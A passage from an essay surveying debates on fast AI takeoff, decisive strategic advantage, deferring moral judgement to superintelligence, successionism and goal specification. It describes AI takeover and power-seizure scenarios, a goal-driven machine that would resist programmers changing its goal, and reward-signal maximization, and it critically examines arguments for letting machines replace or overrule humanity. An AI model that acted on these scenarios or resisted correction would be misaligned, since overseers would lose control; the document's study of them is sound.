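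Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can take over most industries. The possible gains are so large, he wrote, that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. But he asked what could convince anyone that UberTool had that chance, and why people who doubted its plan should find a similar story about AI more reasonable. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community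 of builders and users.

He also argued from economic history that world growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that each time the gains were spread more equally than before. He attributed the more equal spread mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky thought these precedents left out what was new. Science has improved human knowledge without redesigning the human brain, and Engelbart's tools did not make his team much better at inventing tools. An AI that could rewrite the part of itself that makes improvements would have a much stronger feedback loop. To show how unstable competition could then become, he imagined software copies of human researchers running ten thousand times as fast as people, so that they do about a year of work in fifty minutes. In his scenario, one state finds a way to make its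 researchers think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. Its researchers gain an extra half-year of work, in which they find two more improvements of the same size, making them about 3.4 times as fast as their rivals.

The example depends on manufacturing so advanced that a state can rebuild its computers almost immediately. Yudkowsky accepted that with present technology, a 50% improvement in a laboratory would be just another technology news story, because someone would have to build a new factory to use it.

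Hanson expected trade to keep the groups together. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs might find it hard to use one another's improvements. Even if they managed it, people could not install the improvements in their own brains. Several AI systems might therefore advance side by side and reach a compromise that excludes humanity. This is a serious gap in the argument from diffusion, because technology can spread quickly among machines without reaching people.

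The debate was less about speed than its name suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the foom after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The danger of a lead therefore depends partly on how soon other people find out about it.

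AI development since 2008 has looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies build systems of similar ability, and all of them depend on outside suppliers of chips, electricity and money. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what would happen once an AI could strongly improve itself, and that stage has not clearly begun.

Hanson's most important ethical point doesn't depend on who was right about growth. He warned that a "total war" over technology exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it, because the group's rivals must then prepare for one. People who discuss decisive leads carelessly can therefore help create the contest they fear. Governments have also wasted a great deal of money on technological races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

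### Decisive advantage

Bostrom called this outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence* he suggested that a project that reached strong superintelligence even a few months before the next one might have time to block its competitors. The project could then establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

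A common objection is that no single project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay on the AI Impacts website. On this view, growth would be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and would spread among many projects through trade and theft, while coalitions formed to balance the frontrunner. Kokotajlo replies that a leader can keep its own discoveries secret while buying or copying everyone else's, and so extend its lead even when growth is gradual. But rivals could refuse to sell to a leader that never shares anything, which is roughly what a balancing coalition would do.

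Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Sandberg made the same comparison to argue the opposite. Both can be right about nuclear weapons, which gave the United States an enormous military advantage but not control of the world. Bostrom's term requires preventing every future rival, not just winning a war. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* therefore treats the claim that AI could give a superpower such an advantage as a separate premise that anyone who wants to race China must defend.

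A leader could also get far ahead without an intelligence explosion. The newsletter article *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses a model of two competing blocs to argue that one might win by deploying AI and building infrastructure faster than its rival, even if their systems are equally capable. The model leaves out alliances and third countries, and is not meant as a forecast.

A group inside a country might need a much smaller lead, because it would only have to overpower that country's institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this could happen, citing 2025 research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and civil service could remove that check. Insiders might also plant hidden instructions in military AI systems,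 or a company at the technological frontier might build its own military force.

The possibility that people use AI to take over is the best answer to Nielsen, because the ambition comes from the people and the AI only has to follow instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect this danger to arise before the danger of a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is easier with the help of powerful humans.

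### Why fast learning need not mean fast power

All these scenarios require a group or a machine to turn intelligence into control over the world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists separate conditions for this to end in catastrophe. A superintelligent system must exist, and it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control of something dangerous. The knowledge and control together must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and someone or something must then misuse them. "Quickly" here means within minutes to a couple of weeks.

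A system could therefore become superintelligent in days and still wait months for the results of a physical experiment. It could learn everything it needed and still lack the permissions, keys or equipment to act. In Luuk's simulation of a purely digital task, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When he added slow authorization steps, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. He chose the length of those delays, so the simulation illustrates his argument but does not measure how well real safeguards would work. Luuk also accepts that learning and control can both be fast where everything happens on computers, as with automated financial transfers.

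### When events outrun deliberation

Speed could cause trouble even if nobody had a lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine all the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

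If everything sped up equally, people included, history would be the same except for the dates. But technology could speed up while human thought, elections and treaty negotiations did not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Official schedules can delay decisions as much as people can. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If research moved at ten times its usual pace, about ten months' worth of ordinary progress would happen during a month's delay.

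The missile crisis is the most vivid part of the thought experiment but not the most convincing. Ships, diplomats and the fear of war determined how long Kennedy had to decide, so faster research alone would not have shortened his deadline. Many technologies do not shorten deadlines, though some do, as missiles did by reaching their targets sooner than bombers.

The more general problem is that rapid growth can raise more questions than a government can settle. Suppose a government can settle ten major questions about new technology each year. It can keep up if eight arise, but if eighty arise, it falls another seventy behind each year, and working somewhat harder would not close the gap. It has to settle many questions in advance with general rules, hand some of them to others, or leave them undecided. Speed then changes what officials ought to do, as well as making their work more urgent.

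### Decisions that cannot wait for better advice

One reply is that superintelligent advisers could do the deliberating. If people can build one they have good reason to trust, they could leave most other problems until it is ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where there is little point in spending heavily on a slow search if AI will soon make it far quicker.

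But some decisions must be made earlier. If a group uses moderately capable AI to seize a government, a later superintelligence may not help restore the balance of power, because the same group will control it. Precedents can also outlast the conditions that produced them. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and states may reach major new ones by about 2027. Countries are setting rules on autonomous weapons that could affect how many they later build.

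Other decisions take a long time however good the advice is. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians and company heads usually hold office for years, so if superintelligence arrives in the middle of someone's term, that person will probably decide how to use it. Advice also helps only people who can get it and are willing to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that civil servants who handle sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best AI systems available to the public.

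A group that is far ahead has time to stop and think, because no rival will overtake it in the meantime, but nobody else can correct it. If several groups are close together, none of them can dominate, but each has a reason to act before it has thought enough. The diffusion that Sandberg and Hanson saw as a protection can therefore make careful deliberation harder, unless the groups reach an agreement.

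MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best time for countries to agree to share power is before anyone knows which of them will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, so both could gain by promising in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to make the promise. Faster growth would leave them less time to reach an agreement.

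## Whether to let a more intelligent mind decide what is right

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that if a machine could reason better than any person about what is good, people should build it and let it decide what to do, rather than take its advice and make the final decision themselves.

### The argument for deference

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky warned that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligent machines would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. He said he would balance the interests of both sides for as long as he could, but would side with the machines if he had to choose.

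He could not work out the ultimate good for himself, so he aimed at greater intelligence as a step towards it. His reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. A more intelligent mind finds those answers more reliably.
3. A mind that finds them will act on them.
4. Creating such a mind therefore matters more than any human plan for it.

Yudkowsky added that superintelligent minds would think of every sound objection a person could raise to their conduct, and that if they exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims, given the same intelligence, would agree to die. This argument cannot be checked by its results, because a machine that killed everyone after discovering a terrible moral truth would look exactly like one that did so because of a programming error.

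He also thought it dangerous to give a machine fixed goals. An order to serve humans does not protect people if the machine's concept of "human" can drift until it includes robots. He preferred a machine that held its goals provisionally, on the strength of the reasons for them. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected the goals to lose their support and the machine to stop acting.

### The Singularitarian Principles

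Two years later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to describe what people who shared his goal had in common. He listed nine principles, which he revised in 2001. The first four define a singularitarian, and the other five describe common opinions that a singularitarian could reject.

- **Singularity:** what people believe about the singularity shapes their characters.
- **Activism:** a singularitarian works to bring it about and does not merely expect it.
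- **Ultratechnology:** it is a natural event that people cause with technology, without magic or destiny.
- **Globalism:** a singularitarian wants it for the whole human race, and not as a private advantage.
- **Apotheosis:** it may allow every human being to grow without limit.
- **Solidarity:** it is humanity's best chance of survival and a goal that everyone could share.
- **Intelligence:** moral judgement depends on intelligence, so greater intelligence deserves respect.
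- **Independence:** each singularitarian pursues the goal personally and owes no obedience to leaders or organizations.
- **Nonsuppression:** singularitarians do not try to suppress technologies that other people are developing.

The principle of globalism has the clearest ethical content. People who expect the first uploaded mind to rule the universe, and want to be that mind, do not count as singularitarians, but people who expect the machines to kill everyone do, provided they accept that they will die too. The principle therefore rules out selfish gambles but not catastrophic ones, and people who are willing to share everyone's fate may still not have everyone's agreement.

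Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky considered what he called a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He thought this might still be a goal for everyone, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. The comparison with old age is weak because people who die of old age usually leave others behind to carry on what they cared about. It also assumes that the machines would be better, which premises 2 and 3 are supposed to establish.

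His case for Nonsuppression was partly practical. Transhumanists who tried to ban one another's favourite technologies would waste their effort, and a ban in democratic countries would leave development to rogue states and terrorists. He also argued on ethical grounds that people, with their evolved emotions, cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, so they should not presume to know better than those developing a technology they fear. He applied this humility only to decisions to stop a dangerous technology, but if people are too unreliable to make those decisions, they are probably also too unreliable to decide to start an irreversible one.

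In the 2001 revision, he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent minds would be "super-ethical", and that this would mean something like kindness and love. He still thought they would probably be super-ethical, but he now called it unknown whether that would mean anything like kindness and love.

### If there are no moral truths to find

Yudkowsky recognized in 1998 that premise 1 was an assumption. He wrote that he "could be suicidally wrong" if morality was a product of evolution and differed from one observer to another. He still prioritized goals that might turn out to be rational over goals he considered arbitrary.

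Ten years later, in a series of blog posts, he explained the thinking behind this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed an argument he had made in 1997, though he warned that he did not fully trust his memory of it. Let p be the probability that life has meaning. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, which he took to be zero. The expected value of any choice is then:

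p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is the same for every choice, so it cannot favour one over another. His younger self concluded that people should always act as if life had meaning. Since philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to agree on that meaning, people needed a superintelligence to find it. He thought anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was claiming either that this would be right, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build the machine.

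Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, still defend versions of this wager. The second term does cancel, because it assigns every outcome the same value, and this would be true whether that value were zero or 100. But the wager leaves out a third possibility, that things matter because people and other creatures care about them, even though no argument would make every possible mind care too.

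Suppose waiting is worth 0 in every case. Building the machine is worth 100 if there is a moral truth that any intelligent mind would find and obey, 0 if nothing matters, and −100 if what matters depends on concerns the machine does not share. If the probabilities of these three cases are 30%, 20% and 50%, the expected value of building is 30 + 0 − 50, or −20. The figures are invented, but they show that waiting can be better than building even if we ignore the case in which nothing matters.

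In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another post in the series, Yudkowsky identified the flaw as treating "universally compelling argument" and "right" as the same thing. He had pressed the point earlier that year in *Could Anything Be Right?*, where he imagined a stone tablet that commands murder and gives no justification any human could ever find appealing. He asked what would make such a commandment morality rather than just writing on a stone. He answered that "morality" has to refer at least roughly to what human brains recognize when they respond to moral arguments. People therefore already know something about it, such as that joy is better than sorrow, other things being equal.

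One reader commented on the post that moral intuitions are as arbitrary as the tablet, since people happen to find them in their DNA instead of on a stone. The objection is reasonable against anyone who claims that human intuitions have special authority over all other minds. But it doesn't help the argument for deference, because a machine would also need a starting point, which would be open to the same objection.

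### Whether greater intelligence would find the answers

Bostrom conditionally accepted much of premise 2 in 2003. He thought a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than people, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He also thought it would be better at predicting a policy's effects.

He suggested a use for such a machine that does not depend on premise 1. People unsure how to value an outcome could ask it how they would have valued that outcome if they had deliberated carefully for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is a question about people, so it may have an answer even if there are no independent moral truths. The answer might differ from person to person. Yudkowsky's later proposal of coherent extrapolated volition develops a similar idea.

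Yudkowsky argued for premise 2 largely from history. A hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the nineteenth century. Anyone who relies on a new moral argument admits that earlier people, who had never heard it, would have got the question wrong. He expected that at least as many fundamental arguments remained undiscovered as he had already found.

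This history is evidence that people learn, but it is weaker evidence that they learn because they become more intelligent. Aristotle defended slavery, and the people who later abolished it were not cleverer than he was. They had heard different arguments and lived under different economic and political conditions, and many had read or listened to people who had been enslaved. A superintelligence might absorb such testimony far more thoroughly than any person could, but it would still need a reason to treat the testimony as morally important.

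Yudkowsky once imagined building a generic superintelligence with no moral assumptions, which he later called a "ghost of perfect emptiness", and expected it to reason its way to the truth. He came to see a serious problem with this plan. Thinking means running a particular computation, and a machine that knows nothing about morality has no grounds for preferring one method of investigating it to another, or even to a Ouija board. It also would not know how to interpret the result. Programmers who claim to know nothing about morality also have no reason to believe that their program computes morality and not something else. Yudkowsky concluded that the designers have to supply at least part of what they had hoped the machine would discover.

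People would also struggle to check the machine's conclusions. A chess program can prove its ability by winning games, but there is no agreed test of ethical judgment. If the machine recommended something that seemed monstrous, people would have to decide whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake. Bostrom warned that artificial minds might avoid some human biases and still make errors that not even the most hapless person would make.

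Sometimes the machine could help by explaining its reasoning. A mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find, and the same may be true of some moral arguments. But if people accept only the conclusions whose arguments they can follow, they are using the machine as an adviser rather than deferring to it.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A skilled con artist may understand trust, shame and gratitude better than an honest person, and use that understanding to choose victims. Similarly, a machine could learn exactly which acts people consider wrong, and perhaps which acts really are wrong, and use that knowledge to predict how people will react.

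Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might reason better about ethics, but he still insisted that its designers would have to give it good motives, because he thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it considered adopting a kinder goal, it would judge the change by its existing goal, and more intelligence would help it see more clearly that a kinder machine would probably make fewer paperclips.

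Human experience may make premise 3 seem more natural than it is. People have many competing desires and often no clear top goal, as Bostrom pointed out, so a moral argument can strengthen one desire against another. Someone who reads about factory farming and stops eating meat usually already cared about animals to some extent. A machine might have no such concern for the argument to strengthen.

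Some philosophers would reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. On this view, a machine that learns all the facts but has no motivation to do right has not made a moral judgement. But if moral judgement requires motivation as well as knowledge, intelligence alone may never produce it.

Long reflection might not lead different minds to agree either. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a story by Yudkowsky in which humans meet intelligent aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The aliens have thought about the practice and endorse it, and they kept it even after they became able to change. Fiction cannot show that such a species is likely, but the idea is not obviously contradictory, and premise 3 requires more than a tendency for some minds to agree.

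The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Because the thesis concerns only what is possible, it does not show that a machine trained on human writing would end up indifferent to human morality. Such a machine might well pick up some human concerns along with human knowledge. If it did, that would be because of its training rather than its intelligence, so people would have good reason to care how it was trained.

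### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1998, Yudkowsky labelled premise 1 an assumption but gave almost no argument for premise 3. He wrote only that superintelligent minds were "more likely to be influenced" by the ultimate good. He later thought he had imagined "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it.

He gave up the idea slowly. By 2000, as he recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he was working full time on how to put a morality into an AI. At first he regarded this as a precaution, reasoning that programmers should obviously choose a design they knew would be friendly over one that might not be. He was still not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

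According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science-fiction story he was trying to write convinced him. In the story, a mindless physical effect forced events towards a particular outcome. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces complicated results, but without foresight. The fictional effect gave him a third example, and he saw that all three could be described as processes that steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, which he called optimization processes. Each needs some way of favouring certain outcomes over others, but the steering itself doesn't determine which outcomes those are.

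He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, by converting everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. A machine that is still looking for its ultimate goal has a reason to collect resources that would help with almost any goal, and this one would never have found a goal to use them for. In 1998 he had expected that a machine would become inert if its reasoning failed.

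Yudkowsky still believed that machine intelligence could grow very quickly and that the results would matter enormously, but he no longer believed that intelligence alone would take care of ethics. He also rejected his old excuse that, with so many lives at stake, he had to proceed on his best guess. He now thought that a best guess might be good enough for choosing what to investigate next, but that people should not build a superintelligence on one.

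### Whether good and evil would still apply

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, raised another doubt about judging superhuman minds by human standards, suggesting that the new era might be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. He thought that frame assumed separate, unchanging minds connected by slow links such as speech. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts directly, copy parts of themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

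Some familiar moral rules would be hard to apply to such minds. If one made a thousand copies of itself, one copy committed a murder, and all of them then merged, it would be unclear whom a court should punish, or how many votes the copies should have had while they were separate. Personal survival also becomes puzzling. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. In his view, an immortal mind would therefore have to keep growing, and might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

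These puzzles mostly concern identity and responsibility. They give no reason to think that torture would stop being bad if the torturer could merge with its neighbours, and the victim might be an ordinary human who could not merge with anyone. They also weaken the case for deference, because minds that had worked out an excellent ethics for their own way of life might not know what was good for people.

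Vinge expected some ethics to survive, perhaps including rules that distinguished self from others by how quickly they could communicate. He saw another hint in Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution to Good rests on Vinge's memory, since he clearly remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find the source.

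Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it. People often treat their equals well partly because equals can return a favour or an injury, but people might be able to do as little for a superintelligence as a chimpanzee can do for a human. A superintelligence might follow the rule out of self-interest if it expected to meet a greater mind one day and thought its own conduct would affect how that mind treated it, but this is a lot to rely on. Vinge suggested, more modestly, that if humans managed to follow the rule, this would be some evidence that such kindness was plausible in the universe, though the way people treat most farm animals suggests that they do not follow it.

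Good's rule also reverses the argument for deference, since it gives the greater mind duties toward the lesser one rather than the authority over it that followed from Yudkowsky's premises.

### Machines as successors

Others continued to hope that machines will be morally better than people after Yudkowsky abandoned that hope. A chapter of *Beyond AI*, which the Lifeboat Foundation has published online, looks forward to virtuous machines whose company people would have to work hard to earn. Others go further and would welcome machines replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence, a position now often called successionism.

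The best-known defender of AI succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He made his case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and again in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single authority that could impose a common plan, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to machines or to augmented people is inevitable, and he encouraged people to think of the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

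Sutton's argument does not require that moral truths exist or that a machine would obey them. But it shows at most that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it, since something inevitable can still be bad. The comparison with offspring also assumes a good deal. Parents do not normally expect their children to replace humanity. Children also inherit human needs and feelings and grow up among people who teach them, while a machine shares human concerns only if its design and training produce them.

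The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Unlike Yudkowsky in 1998, he does not assume that any superintelligence would qualify. This is an improvement, but someone would have to judge whether a machine was worthy before handing over control. People who judged this by their own values would not be deferring to a greater mind, at least at the start. If they let the machine judge its own worth, they would be relying on premise 3 again.

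The successionists' critics in 2025 included Yudkowsky himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that companies grow AI systems through training without understanding them well enough to choose what they will want. If so, people have little reason to expect their successor to be worthy, or even to enjoy its existence. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, especially for people who also admire its progress, so ideas that relieve this discomfort by presenting human replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable are likely to spread. That could explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI, but it doesn't show that successionism is false.

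Vinge's best hope was that humans themselves would become the superhuman minds and remember where they had come from. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike servants. He did not think this was clearly safer than building machines, because humans evolved in deadly competition and a mind designed from scratch might be more benign than one that had started as a person.

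## Control: setting a machine's aims in advance or correcting them later

If greater intelligence does not bring good aims, people have to supply them. Programmers release most software with mistakes and fix them when users complain. That approach might not work for a superintelligence, because people may be unable to change its aims once it exists.

### The argument from initial aims

Bostrom made this case in 2003. His argument has two premises and two conclusions:

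1. The first superintelligence may have no rival, in which case it could defeat any attempt to stop it from pursuing its top goal.
2. A machine with a clear top goal will not deliberately replace that goal with another.
3. If its original goal is a mistake, the mistake may therefore last indefinitely.
4. So the designers need to choose the right goal before the machine becomes superintelligent.

He defended premise 2 with an example about friendship. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, because a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. More generally, an agent that wants X will judge any change to itself by how much X it expects the change to produce. Bostrom's paperclip machine would therefore resist programmers who tried to give it a kinder goal.

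Bostrom saw this stability mainly as a protection. If a superintelligence started out friendly, people could rely on it not to get rid of its friendliness on purpose, so he recommended giving it an explicit top goal. But the same design would protect a goal of making paperclips equally well, which would make a bad choice of goal harder to undo.

Premise 2 covers only deliberate changes, so a machine could still lose its goal through an error in rewriting its own program. It also assumes that the machine has a single clear goal, which people usually do not. A machine might also accept a new goal if refusing would be even worse for its current one. For example, if people could dismantle the paperclip machine, it might accept a new goal that still included some paperclips. This is why the argument also needs premise 1.

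Some mistakes might not lead to a conflict. Bostrom also worried about a "false utopia", which people today might consider desirable even though it had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The people living in it might never ask for a correction.

### Why the aims are hard to write down

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that human values are too complex for anyone to specify easily. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had helped to found. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and ask for a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. The genie is unstoppable and takes everything literally. They consider what it, or a machine like it, might do with several familiar theories:

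- Told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience that such a mind can have.
- Told to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.
- Told to follow fixed rules, it might find that the rules conflict, or that every available action breaks one of them.

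Defining pleasure more carefully may only change the form of the disaster. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If programmers defined pleasure this way, the machine might add as much gloss as possible to whatever people were feeling. If they instead counted any reward signal as pleasure, the machine might ignore people and run trillions of tiny programs with their reward signals set to the maximum.

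In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already objected to lists of principles for a similar reason. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine that learned only ten would ignore the rest. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

These examples show that a short moral theory is dangerous if a machine enforces it with unlimited power and no common sense. A machine might still be able to learn what people value, since children learn a good deal about it without a complete written definition. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence could help people work out what they really meant by a request, so that bad wording would matter less. But the machine would have to care what people meant, so the designers would still have to get at least one aim right.

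Muehlhauser and Helm reach a similar conclusion. They recommend further work on "ideal preference" theories, which are based on what people would want under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts. Designers would then specify a way to find out what people value instead of listing it all themselves.

### Goals that a machine treats as guesses

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to design a machine that would welcome correction. By "Friendly AI" he meant systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even after becoming far more intelligent than their makers. He therefore ruled out safeguards that depended on the machine being ignorant or slow-witted, because such safeguards would eventually fail. His ideal machine would do the right thing even if all its programmers had given it the wrong definition of "right". If a later researcher worked out a better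 philosophy of friendliness, the machine would redesign itself to match.

To make this possible, the machine would treat its stated goals as guesses about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics".

He imagined a planet where two political parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents, so a machine that controls traffic could settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. This is the easy case because the parties share a sound aim and only a factual belief needs correcting.

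The aim itself might also be incomplete. Suppose the programmers tell the machine to minimize accidents, and it slows every car to walking pace. If its goal were fixed, their complaints would only be an obstacle. If it treated the goal as a guess, it might begin with 80% confidence that they care only about accidents, leaving a 20% chance that they also care about getting to work. People who cared only about accidents would be unlikely to complain (say 5%), while people who also wanted to get to work almost certainly would (say 90%). After hearing the complaints, the machine should put the probability that they also want to get to work at:

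(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

It would then raise the speed limit because it wanted to. This is a good answer to premise 2, because the machine's stable desire to get the goal right gives it a reason to change its current version of the goal.

The method still needs a sound starting point. If the machine initially gives the right answer a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability. The machine also needs a correct idea of what counts as evidence, or it might frighten people to stop them complaining. Designers must still get the method of correction right, although they no longer have to get every aim right in advance, and Bostrom's argument applies to that method too.

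### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should try to find out people's "volition", meaning what they would want if they understood the situation better. This can differ from what they decide. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

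The process would start from the wishes of everyone now alive, and the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky considered what he would advise terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to consult only one another, so he thought he should not consult only people like himself. The starting group excludes animals, but its members' extrapolated wishes could later add chimpanzees, for instance. He also decided against starting with a separate process for each person, because separate processes could not redesign the rules that connected them, while a collective process could still hand control to individuals later.

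The machine would then model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had matured further together. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The machine would discount the wish to kill, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

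Such predictions would vary in quality, so Yudkowsky described three ways in which they could be unreliable:

- "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want.
- "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Blocking an action should be easier than getting agreement to it, and the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards one particular future. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the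 machine might stop people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with cheesecake.

An example with three people shows how this might work. The machine could release an optional drug that stops ageing. Ana is strongly in favour. Ben is against it because he thinks the larger population would starve, but the machine has information showing that there will be plenty of food. Chloe has thought about the question for years and believes that nobody should escape a natural death. Yudkowsky gave no formula, so the scores here are only illustrative. They run from −10 to 10, and opposition counts double to make the release easier to block.

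| Person | Wish now | Extrapolated wish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | −6 | 5 |
| Chloe | −4 | −4 |
| Total, with opposition counted double | −12 | 5 |

Ben would change his mind if he knew the facts, so the total becomes positive and the machine releases the drug. Chloe still disagrees and loses, although she does not have to take the drug. If her objection were −7, the total would be −1 and the machine would do nothing. If the machine could not predict whether further reflection would leave her at −2 or −8, the total might be 9 or −3, and the machine should keep the option open, perhaps by storing the formula without releasing the drug.

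Yudkowsky wanted the machine to wait when the future depends on choices that people have not yet made. If humanity's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, he thought a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

The choice of weights can change the outcome. If opposition counted four times as much as support, Chloe's original objection would be enough to stop the drug. Yudkowsky expected the process to rewrite its own rules, since its main purpose was to find out what program humanity would want to run. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that his rules for weighing agreement might make this rewriting too difficult, and that a strong enough agreement should perhaps be able to replace them outright. But there would still have to be a rule for when the old ones could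 be replaced. He accepted that the programmers' starting point might hugely affect the outcome.

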